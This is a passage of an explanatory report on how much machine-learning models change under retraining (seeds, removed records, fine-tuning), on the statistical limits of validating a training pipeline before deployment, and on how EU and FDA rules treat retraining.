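Cormier and colleagues also tried to reduce churn. On three datasets, they trained a first model and then a successor with more records and more features. If the first model was right about a training example, they moved the successor's label for that example halfway towards the first model's prediction. If it was wrong, they kept the label's direction but halved its size. Churn fell for all three learning methods on all three datasets, generally by about 20% and once by 46%, while the successor's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This method brings a new model's predictions closer to the old one's, but it doesn't show how different the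 old model would have been if trained on slightly different data.

#### A whole new sample

The same paper has a theorem about training on an entirely new sample. It gives a sharper bound than adding up n single replacements, because the effects of independent records partly cancel. If replacing one record never moves a score by more than β, then a smoothed version of churn between models from two independent samples is on average at most

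β√(πn)/γ,

where scores below γ in size count as doubtful. With n = 10,000, β = 1/n and γ = 0.2, this is about 9%, and it shrinks as n grows.

The theorem needs a worst-case β, which nobody can supply for most neural networks or decision trees. Without one, retraining on a new sample can change predictions far more than removing a single training example, as Edelhertz and colleagues' bootstrap samples suggest for a decision tree.

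### New seeds for image classifiers

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues showed how much can depend on the seed. They call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from one pretrained checkpoint, varying the seed and how they set the initial weights. They compared the models on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

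| Model | Runs | Accuracy on ImageNet | Churn on ImageNet | Churn on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 30 | 86.2% | 6.4% | 25.3% |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 models on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, yet two of them disagreed on one photograph in six. Churn, the rate of such disagreement, was higher on ObjectNet, partly because of its choice of classes. On ImageNet photographs from the same classes, churn was already 24.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues pixelated the ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to 2.4 points, and a model's accuracy on the original photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

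The 16.0% is a precise average for these 50 models, but the average for untried seeds is less certain. The 50 runs can be split into only 25 pairs that share no run. With 95% confidence, at most 11.3% of all possible pairs have higher churn than the worst of those 25. If the worst pair disagreed on 17% of the photographs, the average over all seeds could be as high as 26%, because that 11.3% of pairs might disagree on every photograph.

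#### When the variation is harmless

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, asked whether some seeds produce better models than others. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points.

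Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with those particular images. Jordan estimates that accuracy on new images from the same source has a standard deviation of 0.033 points across seeds, compared with 0.15 points on the test set. A team that cares only about overall accuracy can therefore train this network once, with any seed.

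Individual predictions still depended on the seed. For example, 36% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 64% got it wrong. Jordan doesn't report churn, but we can work out a minimum from the other figures. Let eᵢ be the share of networks that get image i wrong. Errors on different images were almost independent across runs, so the variance of test accuracy is close to the sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) divided by 10,000². The probability that exactly one of two networks is right about image i is 2eᵢ(1 − eᵢ). Jordan's independence formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, so the average of this probability over the images is

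2 × 10,000 × 0.00145² ≈ 4.2%.

Churn is at least that high, since it also includes images that both networks get wrong in different ways. Two networks of almost identical quality therefore disagree on at least one image in 24.

This many runs can also show that severe failures are rare. All 60,000 accuracies fell within 1.4 points of each other, so no run collapsed. With 95% confidence, fewer than one seed in 20,000 makes this pipeline collapse on this training set. This bound doesn't apply to other training data or to smaller failures that barely affect accuracy.

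Jordan found two exceptions to the reassuring result. The first was the language model BERT-large, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. Over 1,000 runs, its accuracy on new cases had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. The second was data unlike the training set. Across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same pattern. Accuracy on ImageNet varied about as much as it would if errors were randomly scattered, but accuracy on ObjectNet varied clearly more.

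### Removing one record

In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) ran the experiments closest to the definition of (ε, δ)-stability. They trained neural networks on five datasets, then removed one record and retrained with the same seed and starting weights, switching off the small random variations that graphics processors (GPUs) introduce. They did this for 100 different records per dataset (50 for a dataset of faces) and counted the people or images whose prediction changed in at least one retraining.

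The share ranged from about 4% to 77%. It was about 7% for German credit applicants, 10% for people in US census data, and 77% for pairs of faces that the model had to match. Removing one 39-year-old service worker from the census data changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the total. One was for a self-employed 51-year-old woman, whom the original model had classed as a high earner with 87% confidence.

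These shares count a prediction as changed if any one of the removals changes it, so they are not instability rates. If at least one of 100 removals affects 7% of applicants, the average removal affects between 0.07% and 7% of applicants. The lower figure applies if each removal affects different people, and the upper one if they all affect the same people. In the face experiment, the software also drew pairs of faces at random during training, so some changes may have had nothing to do with the missing image, although Black and Fredrikson report similar behaviour with a smaller, fixed set of pairs.

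All the removals for a dataset also start from the same training set, so together they provide about as much evidence about the population as one batch of the binomial test.

Linear models changed far fewer predictions than the neural networks on every dataset except the faces, and nearly all the predictions they changed were close to the decision threshold. The neural networks also reversed confident predictions. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two models are less likely to disagree about a case when both are confident and their probabilities are close. The networks' probabilities were not always close. The match score for one pair of faces fell from 0.84 to 0.07 when a third person's image was removed from the training set.

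#### Is a missing record just another seed?

Black and Fredrikson repeated the comparison with 100 different seeds instead of 100 removals. New seeds changed more predictions than removals did on the German credit and clothing image data, and fewer on the census and seizure data. Overall, the two effects were similar in size.

A likely explanation is that neural network training amplifies any small disturbance. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much churn as a new seed. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed the result, though it depended on how long training lasted. Removing a record disturbs training at least as much as changing one bit. For networks like these, δ* may therefore be close to the seed instability rate, which takes much less computation to measure. This is only a pattern in the experiments so far, and an algorithm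 with a hidden dependence on a rare record would be an exception.

Soloff and colleagues ran the fullest leave-one-out experiments, removing every record in turn from simulated datasets. With 500 records, their bagging theorem guarantees that at most one removal in ten moves a score by more than 0.07. Without bagging, a network with one hidden layer of 40 units slightly exceeded the theorem's limits, and regression trees up to 50 levels deep exceeded them by much more. Subbagging made both more stable. Each experiment used one dataset and one test point, so the 500 retrainings give the exact share of influential records for that point but very little information about other datasets.

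### Pretraining a language model again

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, is usually too expensive to repeat. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs of small models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the starting weights and how the software shuffled and packed the text.

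Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly consistent across seeds, but models trained with different seeds often answered the same question differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (unrelated to the data ratio κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, they agree 25% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.5 then means they agree 62.5% of the time, so churn is 37.5%. These models are weak by current standards and guess on many questions, so stronger models might agree more often.

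Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the ten runs at the largest size, with unusual accuracy and sudden spikes in the training loss. They found none at the four smaller sizes. Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often such failures happen. With two failures in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 56%.

Pretraining seeds also affect behaviour that matters for safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared how 150 models responded to the same harmful requests. The average correlation between models' refusal patterns was 0.984 when only the seed for later training differed, 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and 0.779 when the pretraining data differed too. The same ordering held for all 25 pretraining datasets. Each dataset had only three pretraining runs, so the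 evidence is strong for the average across datasets but weak for any one of them.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, starting weights and data. The two new models matched each other and the original only slightly more closely than models trained with different seeds matched one another. Small variations in how GPUs carry out calculations were apparently enough to make the runs diverge. At this scale, a team that used the same seed for two runs might in effect be measuring stability with independent seeds.

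### Fine-tuning and safety

Fine-tuning takes much less compute to repeat, and its results can vary widely. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten fine-tuning runs of the language model RoBERTa on each of several datasets. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another, accuracy was steady at about 51%, but the share of positive cases the model found had a standard deviation of 25.6 points. One run found no positive cases at all, much like the collapsing network in the earlier examples.

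Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned two models on two general-purpose datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, this share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. The models from these two seeds must have differed on at least 40 or so requests, though some of the gap may come from randomness in how the models generate answers.

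Five runs give only a rough idea of the range, because a sixth has a one-in-three chance of falling outside it if the seeds are independent. The direction of the effect was much more reliable. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more likely to fulfil unsafe requests in all four combinations, so the choice of seed doesn't cast much doubt on Fraser and colleagues' main finding. But a team that compared two safety methods with one run each could easily mistake a nine-point difference between seeds for a difference between the methods.

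## What can be validated before deployment

A lender about to deploy a model can test it on held-out data. If the lender plans to retrain every month, it also needs to know about models that its pipeline has not produced yet. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, treat these as separate questions, the first about a fitted model's error rate on new cases and the second about the algorithm's average error rate over its seeds and all the training sets of size n that the population could produce.

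### What a holdout set establishes

Suppose the lender has 50,000 labelled records, trains a yes-or-no model on 10,000 of them and keeps 40,000 for testing. If the model misclassifies 5% of the test cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is within about 0.2 percentage points of 5%. This holds whatever the algorithm did, because the test cases had no influence on the model, but only as long as the population doesn't change.

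An error rate can hide a bad model, however. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, repeat an example in which every label is a coin flip. A model that gives each label a probability of 50% is exactly right, and a model that is certain of the same label every time is badly wrong, but both have an accuracy of 50%. Chen and Lei propose a test that can tell them apart:

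1. Give each held-out case an artificial label, drawn at random using the model's probabilities.
2. On part of the data, train a second classifier to distinguish real labels from artificial ones.
3. On the rest, check how well it does.

If the model's probabilities are correct, the second classifier cannot do better than guessing. The test starts from the assumption that the model is close enough to the truth, so it can expose a bad model, but a pass is weaker evidence that the model is good. The test's error rate is approximate and depends on the second classifier's training procedure being stable. The lender can reduce this problem by choosing a procedure with proven stability.

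### Testing the algorithm's average error

Now suppose the lender wants to show that the algorithm's average error is below 10%, using a test that is valid for every algorithm and population. Let R be the true average error, τ the limit it has to beat, N the number of labelled records, and R_max the error of the worst possible model. Luo and Barber prove that if the loss is bounded, and the records can take infinitely many values, the power of any black-box test is at most about

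α · ((R_max − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/n).

If the worst possible model is wrong about everyone, R_max is 1. The formula is then the same as the limit for stability tests, with R in place of δ\* and τ in place of δ.

For the lender, N/n is 5. If R = 5%, R_max = 97% and α = 5%, the test's power is at most 6.6%. The lender therefore has almost no chance of showing that the algorithm's average error rate is below 10%, even though it can be almost certain that its trained model is wrong about 5% of the time.

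The number follows from an argument like the one about the rare label. Suppose a second algorithm copies the first, except that it returns the worst possible model whenever the training set contains a particular rare value. If 5.4% of training sets contain that value, the average error rises from 5% to 10%. There is a 76% chance that the lender's 50,000 records don't contain the value, and in that case no test can tell the two algorithms apart. A valid test may certify the second algorithm at most 5% of the time, so it can certify the first at most 5%/0.76, or about 6.6%, of the time.

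A version of the binomial test comes close to this limit. It trains once per batch, instead of the two times a stability test needs, and checks the prediction for one further labelled record. Unlabelled records can't serve as test points here, because the lender has to know the right answer. With 100 batches, or about a million records, this test would certify the lender's algorithm 58% of the time. A smaller n would give the lender more batches, but the models would probably be less accurate, and the result would apply to those weaker models.

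#### A yes-or-no example

Luo and Barber illustrate the limit with a problem in which half the labels are 1 and a perfect classifier exists. The analyst has n + 1 labelled records and asks only whether the algorithm beats coin-flipping, so τ = 0.5.

The binomial test trains on n records and predicts the label of the last one. If the prediction is wrong, the test issues no certificate. If the prediction is right, the test issues one with probability 2α, which is 10% for α = 5%. An algorithm that guesses is right half the time, so it gets a certificate 5% of the time, which the rule allows. An algorithm that never makes a mistake gets one 10% of the time, and no black-box test can do noticeably better.

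With more data, it is at least easy to certify that an algorithm beats a coin flip. Five batches are enough to certify a perfect algorithm every time, and one with a 10% error rate about 63% of the time. Certifying that an algorithm's average error is below 10% takes 29 batches, even if the algorithm is perfect.

#### Losses without a ceiling

If the loss has no upper bound, as with squared error on amounts that can be arbitrarily large, Luo and Barber prove that power can never exceed α, however much data the analyst has. As in the example of the bank's average loss, whatever the sample size, a failure can be too rare to show up in the sample and still produce a loss large enough to raise the algorithm's average loss to τ.

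The lender can sometimes remove this problem. If its labels are shares of a loan between 0 and 1, it can take the algorithm's predictions and set any below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. The squared error then never exceeds 1, so the limit for bounded losses applies instead.

#### Comparing two pipelines

The same difficulty arises when a team chooses between two pipelines. Luo and Barber show that comparing two algorithms is a special case of testing one, and that the power of the comparison is at most about α(1 + Δ/Δ_max)^(N/n). Here Δ is the better algorithm's average advantage, and Δ_max is the largest advantage any model could have over another.

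Suppose one of the lender's pipelines has an average error two percentage points lower than the other's, and Δ_max is 94 points. With N/n = 5, a valid test detects the better pipeline at most 5.6% of the time. Comparing one fitted model from each pipeline is much easier. If the two models give different predictions for 10% of applicants, 40,000 test cases are enough to measure the gap between their error rates to within about 0.3 points.

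The right comparison depends on what the team will do next. A team choosing which of two existing models to deploy only needs to compare those models. A researcher who recommends a new training method is making a claim about algorithms, and a better result on one training set is weak evidence for it.

### Why assuming stability rarely helps

A stable algorithm's models barely change when the data change slightly. Luo and Barber find that this stability must be extreme for one model to represent all of them and so close the gap between the two questions.

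Let β₂ be the root mean square change in the loss at a new point when one of n training records is removed. For a deterministic algorithm, the root mean square gap between one model's error and the algorithm's average error is at most √n · β₂. With n = 10,000, this bound guarantees a gap of at most one percentage point only if β₂ is at most 0.0001. One model's holdout error is then a good estimate of the algorithm's average error, but only because the fitted models all have nearly the same error.

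Now suppose the analyst knows only that β₂ is at most 0.02, or more generally 2/√n for losses between 0 and 1. Luo and Barber prove that even with this small bound, the limit on power is exactly the same as with no stability assumption. At a fixed n, neither result settles the limit for β₂ between 0.0001 and 0.02.

The rare-value algorithm shows how a stable algorithm can have such variable results. Suppose a certain value appears in 10% of training sets of 10,000 records. When the value appears, the algorithm returns a model that is wrong about everyone, and otherwise it returns a perfect model. Removing a random record changes the model only if exactly one record has the value and that record is removed. This happens about once in 100,000 times, so the instability rate δ\* is only 0.001%. The algorithm would meet any (ε, δ) standard a team is likely to set, even though one training set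 in ten produces a useless model.

Here β₂ is about 0.003, so the formula allows a typical gap of 0.31. The true typical gap is 0.30, so the formula is almost exact for this algorithm.

Known stability guarantees vary in how useful they are. For the ridge regression described earlier, with a penalty of 0.1, removing one of n records changes the squared error by at most 20/n. This limits the typical gap to 0.2 at n = 10,000 and 0.02 at n = 1,000,000, so the guarantee is useful when n is large. For subbagging with half-size subsets, the guarantee limits the gap in absolute error to about 0.5, whatever n is. This limit is uninformative because the standard deviation of any quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5. The subbagging guarantee does show that a single record rarely matters, but not that next year's model will be as accurate as this year's.

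### What cross-validation adds

Many teams use cross-validation instead of a single holdout set. In the tenfold version, a team with 50,000 records splits them into ten parts, or folds, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeating until each fold has been tested once. The average of the ten error rates uses all 50,000 records as test cases and covers ten training sets, but any two of those training sets share eight of the ten folds, so they are far from independent.

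It can also be unclear what the average estimates. Lei reviews two groups of theorems that put a margin of error around it. In one group, the target is the average error of the models the team trained, and in the other, it is the algorithm's average error at that training size. Lei gives a condition under which the two targets are interchangeable. Luo and Barber note that the theory for the algorithm's average relies on roughly the same extreme stability that makes a single model sufficient.

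Most teams, though, want to know the error of the final model, which they train on all the data. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) analyzes how accurately k-fold cross-validation estimates that error by splitting the estimate's mean squared error into parts. Two parts dominate when the models' true errors do not vary much between training sets. One is the squared gap between the final model's true error and the average true error of the k models trained during cross-validation. The other is the covariance between the folds' estimates, which matters because errors in the same direction do not cancel when averaged.

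With n new test cases, the estimate's mean squared error would be of order 1/n. Nachum and colleagues prove that k-fold cross-validation cannot guarantee this when k is large. For every algorithm that minimises training error, some population makes the mean squared error at least of order √k/n. They also construct algorithms for which it is of order k/n in the worst case, no better, up to a constant factor, than testing on a single fold. For such an algorithm, tenfold cross-validation on 50,000 records might be only about as accurate as testing on 5,000 new cases.

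The folds can fail together even with a very simple algorithm, such as the majority rule, which ignores the descriptions and always predicts the most common label in its training set. If it has 10,000 coin-flip labels that split exactly 5,000 to 5,000, leaving out a record labelled 1 puts the 0s in the majority, so the rule predicts 0 and is wrong. The same happens for every record, and leave-one-out cross-validation reports an error of 100% when the true error is 50%. An exact tie has a probability of only 0.8%, but that is enough to raise the root mean square error of the estimate to about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for a separate test set of 10,000 cases.

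Nachum and colleagues show that three folds are enough to bring the majority rule's mean squared error down to order 1/n. For an algorithm that learns linear functions, they find that using as many folds as possible is better, because its models change a lot when it loses a large fold. No single number of folds therefore suits every algorithm, and a team that knows nothing about its algorithm's stability has no principled way to choose one.

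### A plan for 100,000 records

Suppose a team with 100,000 labelled records and plenty of unlabelled ones wants to certify that its pipeline is stable at δ = 0.05 with α = 0.05. If it trains on all the labelled records, κ is 1, and a valid test has power of at most 5.3%.

A certificate that doesn't depend on a random draw requires 59 clean batches, which means 118 training runs and at most 1,694 records per batch. Together, the runs use about 200,000 data points, the same as two full-size runs, so computing time is not the obstacle. But a pipeline with a true instability rate of 1% passes all 59 batches only 55% of the time.

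The team can also choose a different n and report an upper bound on δ\* instead of a verdict. The table shows the bound at 95% confidence if no prediction moves by more than ε in any batch. The tests in each row use about the same total computation.

| Training size (n) | Batches | Upper bound on δ\* |
|---|---|---|
| 334 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,694 | 59 | 5.0% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 45% |
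| 50,000 | 2 | 78% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 95% |

The strong statements are about models much smaller than the one the team will deploy, and the statement about the deployed size is nearly uninformative. The team must choose the row before it sees any results.

#### What would justify extrapolating

If the team obtains its certificate at n = 1,694, it cannot assume that the pipeline is also stable at n = 100,000. Larger training sets often dilute the influence of each record, but they also contain more rare records.

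The pipeline with the faulty currency conversion shows the danger. It is unstable only when the training data include a foreign loan, and only one loan in 50,000 is foreign. At a training set size of 1,694 records, 3.3% of training sets include a foreign loan, so the pipeline is stable at δ = 0.05 and a certificate for that size would be correct. At n = 100,000, 86% of training sets include one, and the instability rate is about 86%. There is about a 13.5% chance that none of the records the team uses is a foreign loan, in which case all 59 batches would be clean.

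The best justification for extrapolating is a proof that covers all sizes, such as the k/n bound for nearest-neighbour votes, which becomes tighter as n grows. Without a proof, someone who can read the code can at least look for steps that depend on the number of records, such as a switch to another type of model, automatic tuning, an early-stopping rule, or a learning rate that changes with the length of training. They should also look for special treatment of rare values, which a small training set will seldom contain.

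Tests at several training set sizes can support the argument that predictions will also be stable at larger sizes. If the typical movement in predictions halves each time n doubles, from 500 to 1,000 to 2,000, a reversal at 100,000 seems less likely. But the trend cannot exclude one, so the team should state next to the certificate that it assumes no reversal. Luo and Barber cite a similar remark by Thomas Dietterich in 1998, that conclusions about algorithms must assume that performance changes smoothly with training set size.

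The team should also use its single batch of 100,000 records to look for instability at full size. A large change in a prediction would be good evidence against the stability assumption, but finding no change would be only weak evidence for it. A team that needs a guarantee at full size would do better to average many models. With ideal subbagging on half-size subsets, at most 5% of removals can change a prediction by more than 0.007 at this sample size.

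### Three deployment situations

How much a team can validate before deployment depends largely on how often it can afford to train the model. The table compares a cheap model that a lender retrains every week, an expensive model that a company retrains once or twice a year, and a large model that a laboratory trains once at full scale.

| Statement | Cheap, weekly | Costly, rare | Large, once |
|---|---|---|---|
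| This model's error on the tested population | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much the seed matters at full size | A valid upper bound | A rough range | Unknown |
| Churn from the previous version | Yes, every week | Yes, at each update | Yes, but it mixes many changes |
| Guaranteed stability at full size | By proof or averaging | Only if a proof covers the retrained part | No |

#### A cheap model retrained every week

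If a training run takes a minute, the lender can run 118 of them in about two hours, enough for 59 pairs that differ only in their seeds. If the two models in every pair agree about that pair's applicant, the lender can certify a seed instability rate of at most 5% for the current dataset. That certificate no longer applies once the lender retrains on next week's dataset. Averaging many models is also feasible here, and its guarantee still applies after retraining because the theorem holds for every training set. The guarantee depends on the averaging code, however, so a change to that code requires a new review.

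Some checks concern the fitted model, and the lender has to repeat them every week. It needs to measure the new model's error on recent labelled cases, both overall and for important groups of applicants, as well as the churn from the deployed model and the share of scores close to the approval threshold. Loans take months or years to succeed or fail, so the error figures will always describe somewhat older applicants. The lender can compute churn and the share of scores near the threshold on this week's applications, because neither requires labels.

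Weekly testing gives bad models repeated chances to pass. If a test lets a bad model through 5% of the time, and the pipeline produced a bad model every week for a year, the chance that at least one would pass is 93%. The lender can use a stricter test or keep monitoring each model after release. It should also refresh its test data, because developers who see results on the same cases every week will gradually fit the pipeline to them.

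After a year the lender has 52 models and 51 churn figures, which help it spot an unusual update. The figures are not independent, because successive models share most of their data and consecutive comparisons share a model. Even if the lender keeps only the 26 pairs that have no model in common, and assumes that they are independent and that nothing changes over time, low churn in all 26 would show only that at most 11% of updates have high churn.

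#### A costly model retrained rarely

A company that fine-tunes a language model twice a year may be able to afford five runs each time. Five runs provide only two pairs that share no run. If the predictions within each pair agree on its test cases, the 95% upper bound on the seed instability rate is still 78%. The runs are more useful for detecting severe problems, such as frequent collapse, which will probably appear in at least one of them.

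If the company deploys the best of the five models, it should measure that model again on data that wasn't used to choose it. Part of that model's advantage over the other four is luck, and in Jordan's experiment with small image classifiers, almost all of the best model's advantage was luck.

Churn between the old and new versions is easy to measure precisely but hard to interpret. If it is 9%, the new data might have caused most of the changes, or a new seed alone might have produced nearly as many. To help distinguish these, the company can retrain once on the old data with a new seed and compare the result with the old model. If that churn is 8%, there is little reason to attribute most of the changes to the new data, though a single extra run gives only a rough answer.

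A guarantee may be possible if the company retrains only a small final part of the model that somebody can analyse. Otherwise the company has evidence about a few models but no guarantee about the next one. It has to repeat every evaluation it relied on for the old model, including any safety tests, on the new one. With two updates a year, this is a reasonable amount of work.

#### A large model trained once

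A laboratory that spends most of its budget on one full-scale training run cannot test stability at that scale, because it has no second run to compare with the first. Like the team that trains on all 100,000 records, it also has no spare data. Luo and Barber's limit for small training budgets applies as well.

Training only one model is less of a limitation if the laboratory deploys that model, because its users depend on that model and the laboratory can test it as thoroughly as it likes. But one model is weak evidence for a claim about the training procedure, for instance that it reliably produces models that refuse dangerous requests. At 95% confidence, one success shows only that the procedure fails at most 95% of the time.

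Laboratories usually substitute smaller training runs for repeated full-size ones. Smaller runs can show that a procedure is sensitive to its seed, but stable results at small scale are weaker evidence that the full-size model will be stable. Van der Wal and colleagues found outlying runs only at their largest model size, though size may not have been the cause. Churn between a laboratory's previous model and its new one does not measure stability under retraining, because the two usually differ in size, data and method as well as seed.

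The laboratory will probably keep changing the model after the main training run. Each round of fine-tuning produces a new fitted model, and earlier test results don't automatically apply to it. Safety tests in particular need repeating, since Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more likely to fulfil unsafe requests.

### What official rules ask for

Rules for high-stakes AI systems require evidence about accuracy, and some cover planned updates. The main EU and US rules focus on the models a company releases, not on how much its models would vary if it retrained them.

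#### The EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". In the instructions for use, providers must state the accuracy levels and the accuracy measures they used. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

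Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, as might happen if a lender trained its model only on applicants the model had approved. The article does not mention repeated training runs, seeds or churn, and it sets no limit on how much individual predictions may change between versions. A regulator could perhaps read "consistently" as covering retraining, but a provider could argue that two versions with the same accuracy perform consistently, even if their predictions differ for many people.

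The article leaves it to the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, so later documents may be more specific. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance.

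The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

#### FDA guidance on planned changes

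Nonbinding US guidance on medical devices covers retraining in much more detail. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) explains how a manufacturer can get planned updates to an AI-enabled device approved in advance.

The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. In the 2024 text, FDA asks what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or drift in the data. The manufacturer should keep its test data away from developers and, if it reuses the data, explain how it will stop them from learning too much about it. It should compare each updated device with the original as well as with the previous version, so that a series of small declines is less likely to go unnoticed.

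The manufacturer also sets its acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails them and the cause lies in the plan itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. One of FDA's examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to reduce false alarms, and may release the new version without another application if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within an agreed margin.

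These checks apply to each fitted model, and a company that retrains regularly would need most of them anyway. The sections on retraining and performance evaluation do not call for the manufacturer to train the model several times on the same data, or to test whether removing one patient's record changes the results for other patients. The guidance mentions bagging only as one of several methods that may help reduce bias.

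FDA comes closest to addressing churn in a list of questions for manufacturers. One is whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. A manufacturer that reran the data would learn which patients an update affects, which it could not learn by comparing the two models' accuracy.

A separate FDA draft from January 2025 recommends evaluating a device's repeatability and reproducibility where feasible, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. This could involve, for example, testing the device with simulated or clinical data. A manufacturer could run such tests on a single fitted model without retraining it.
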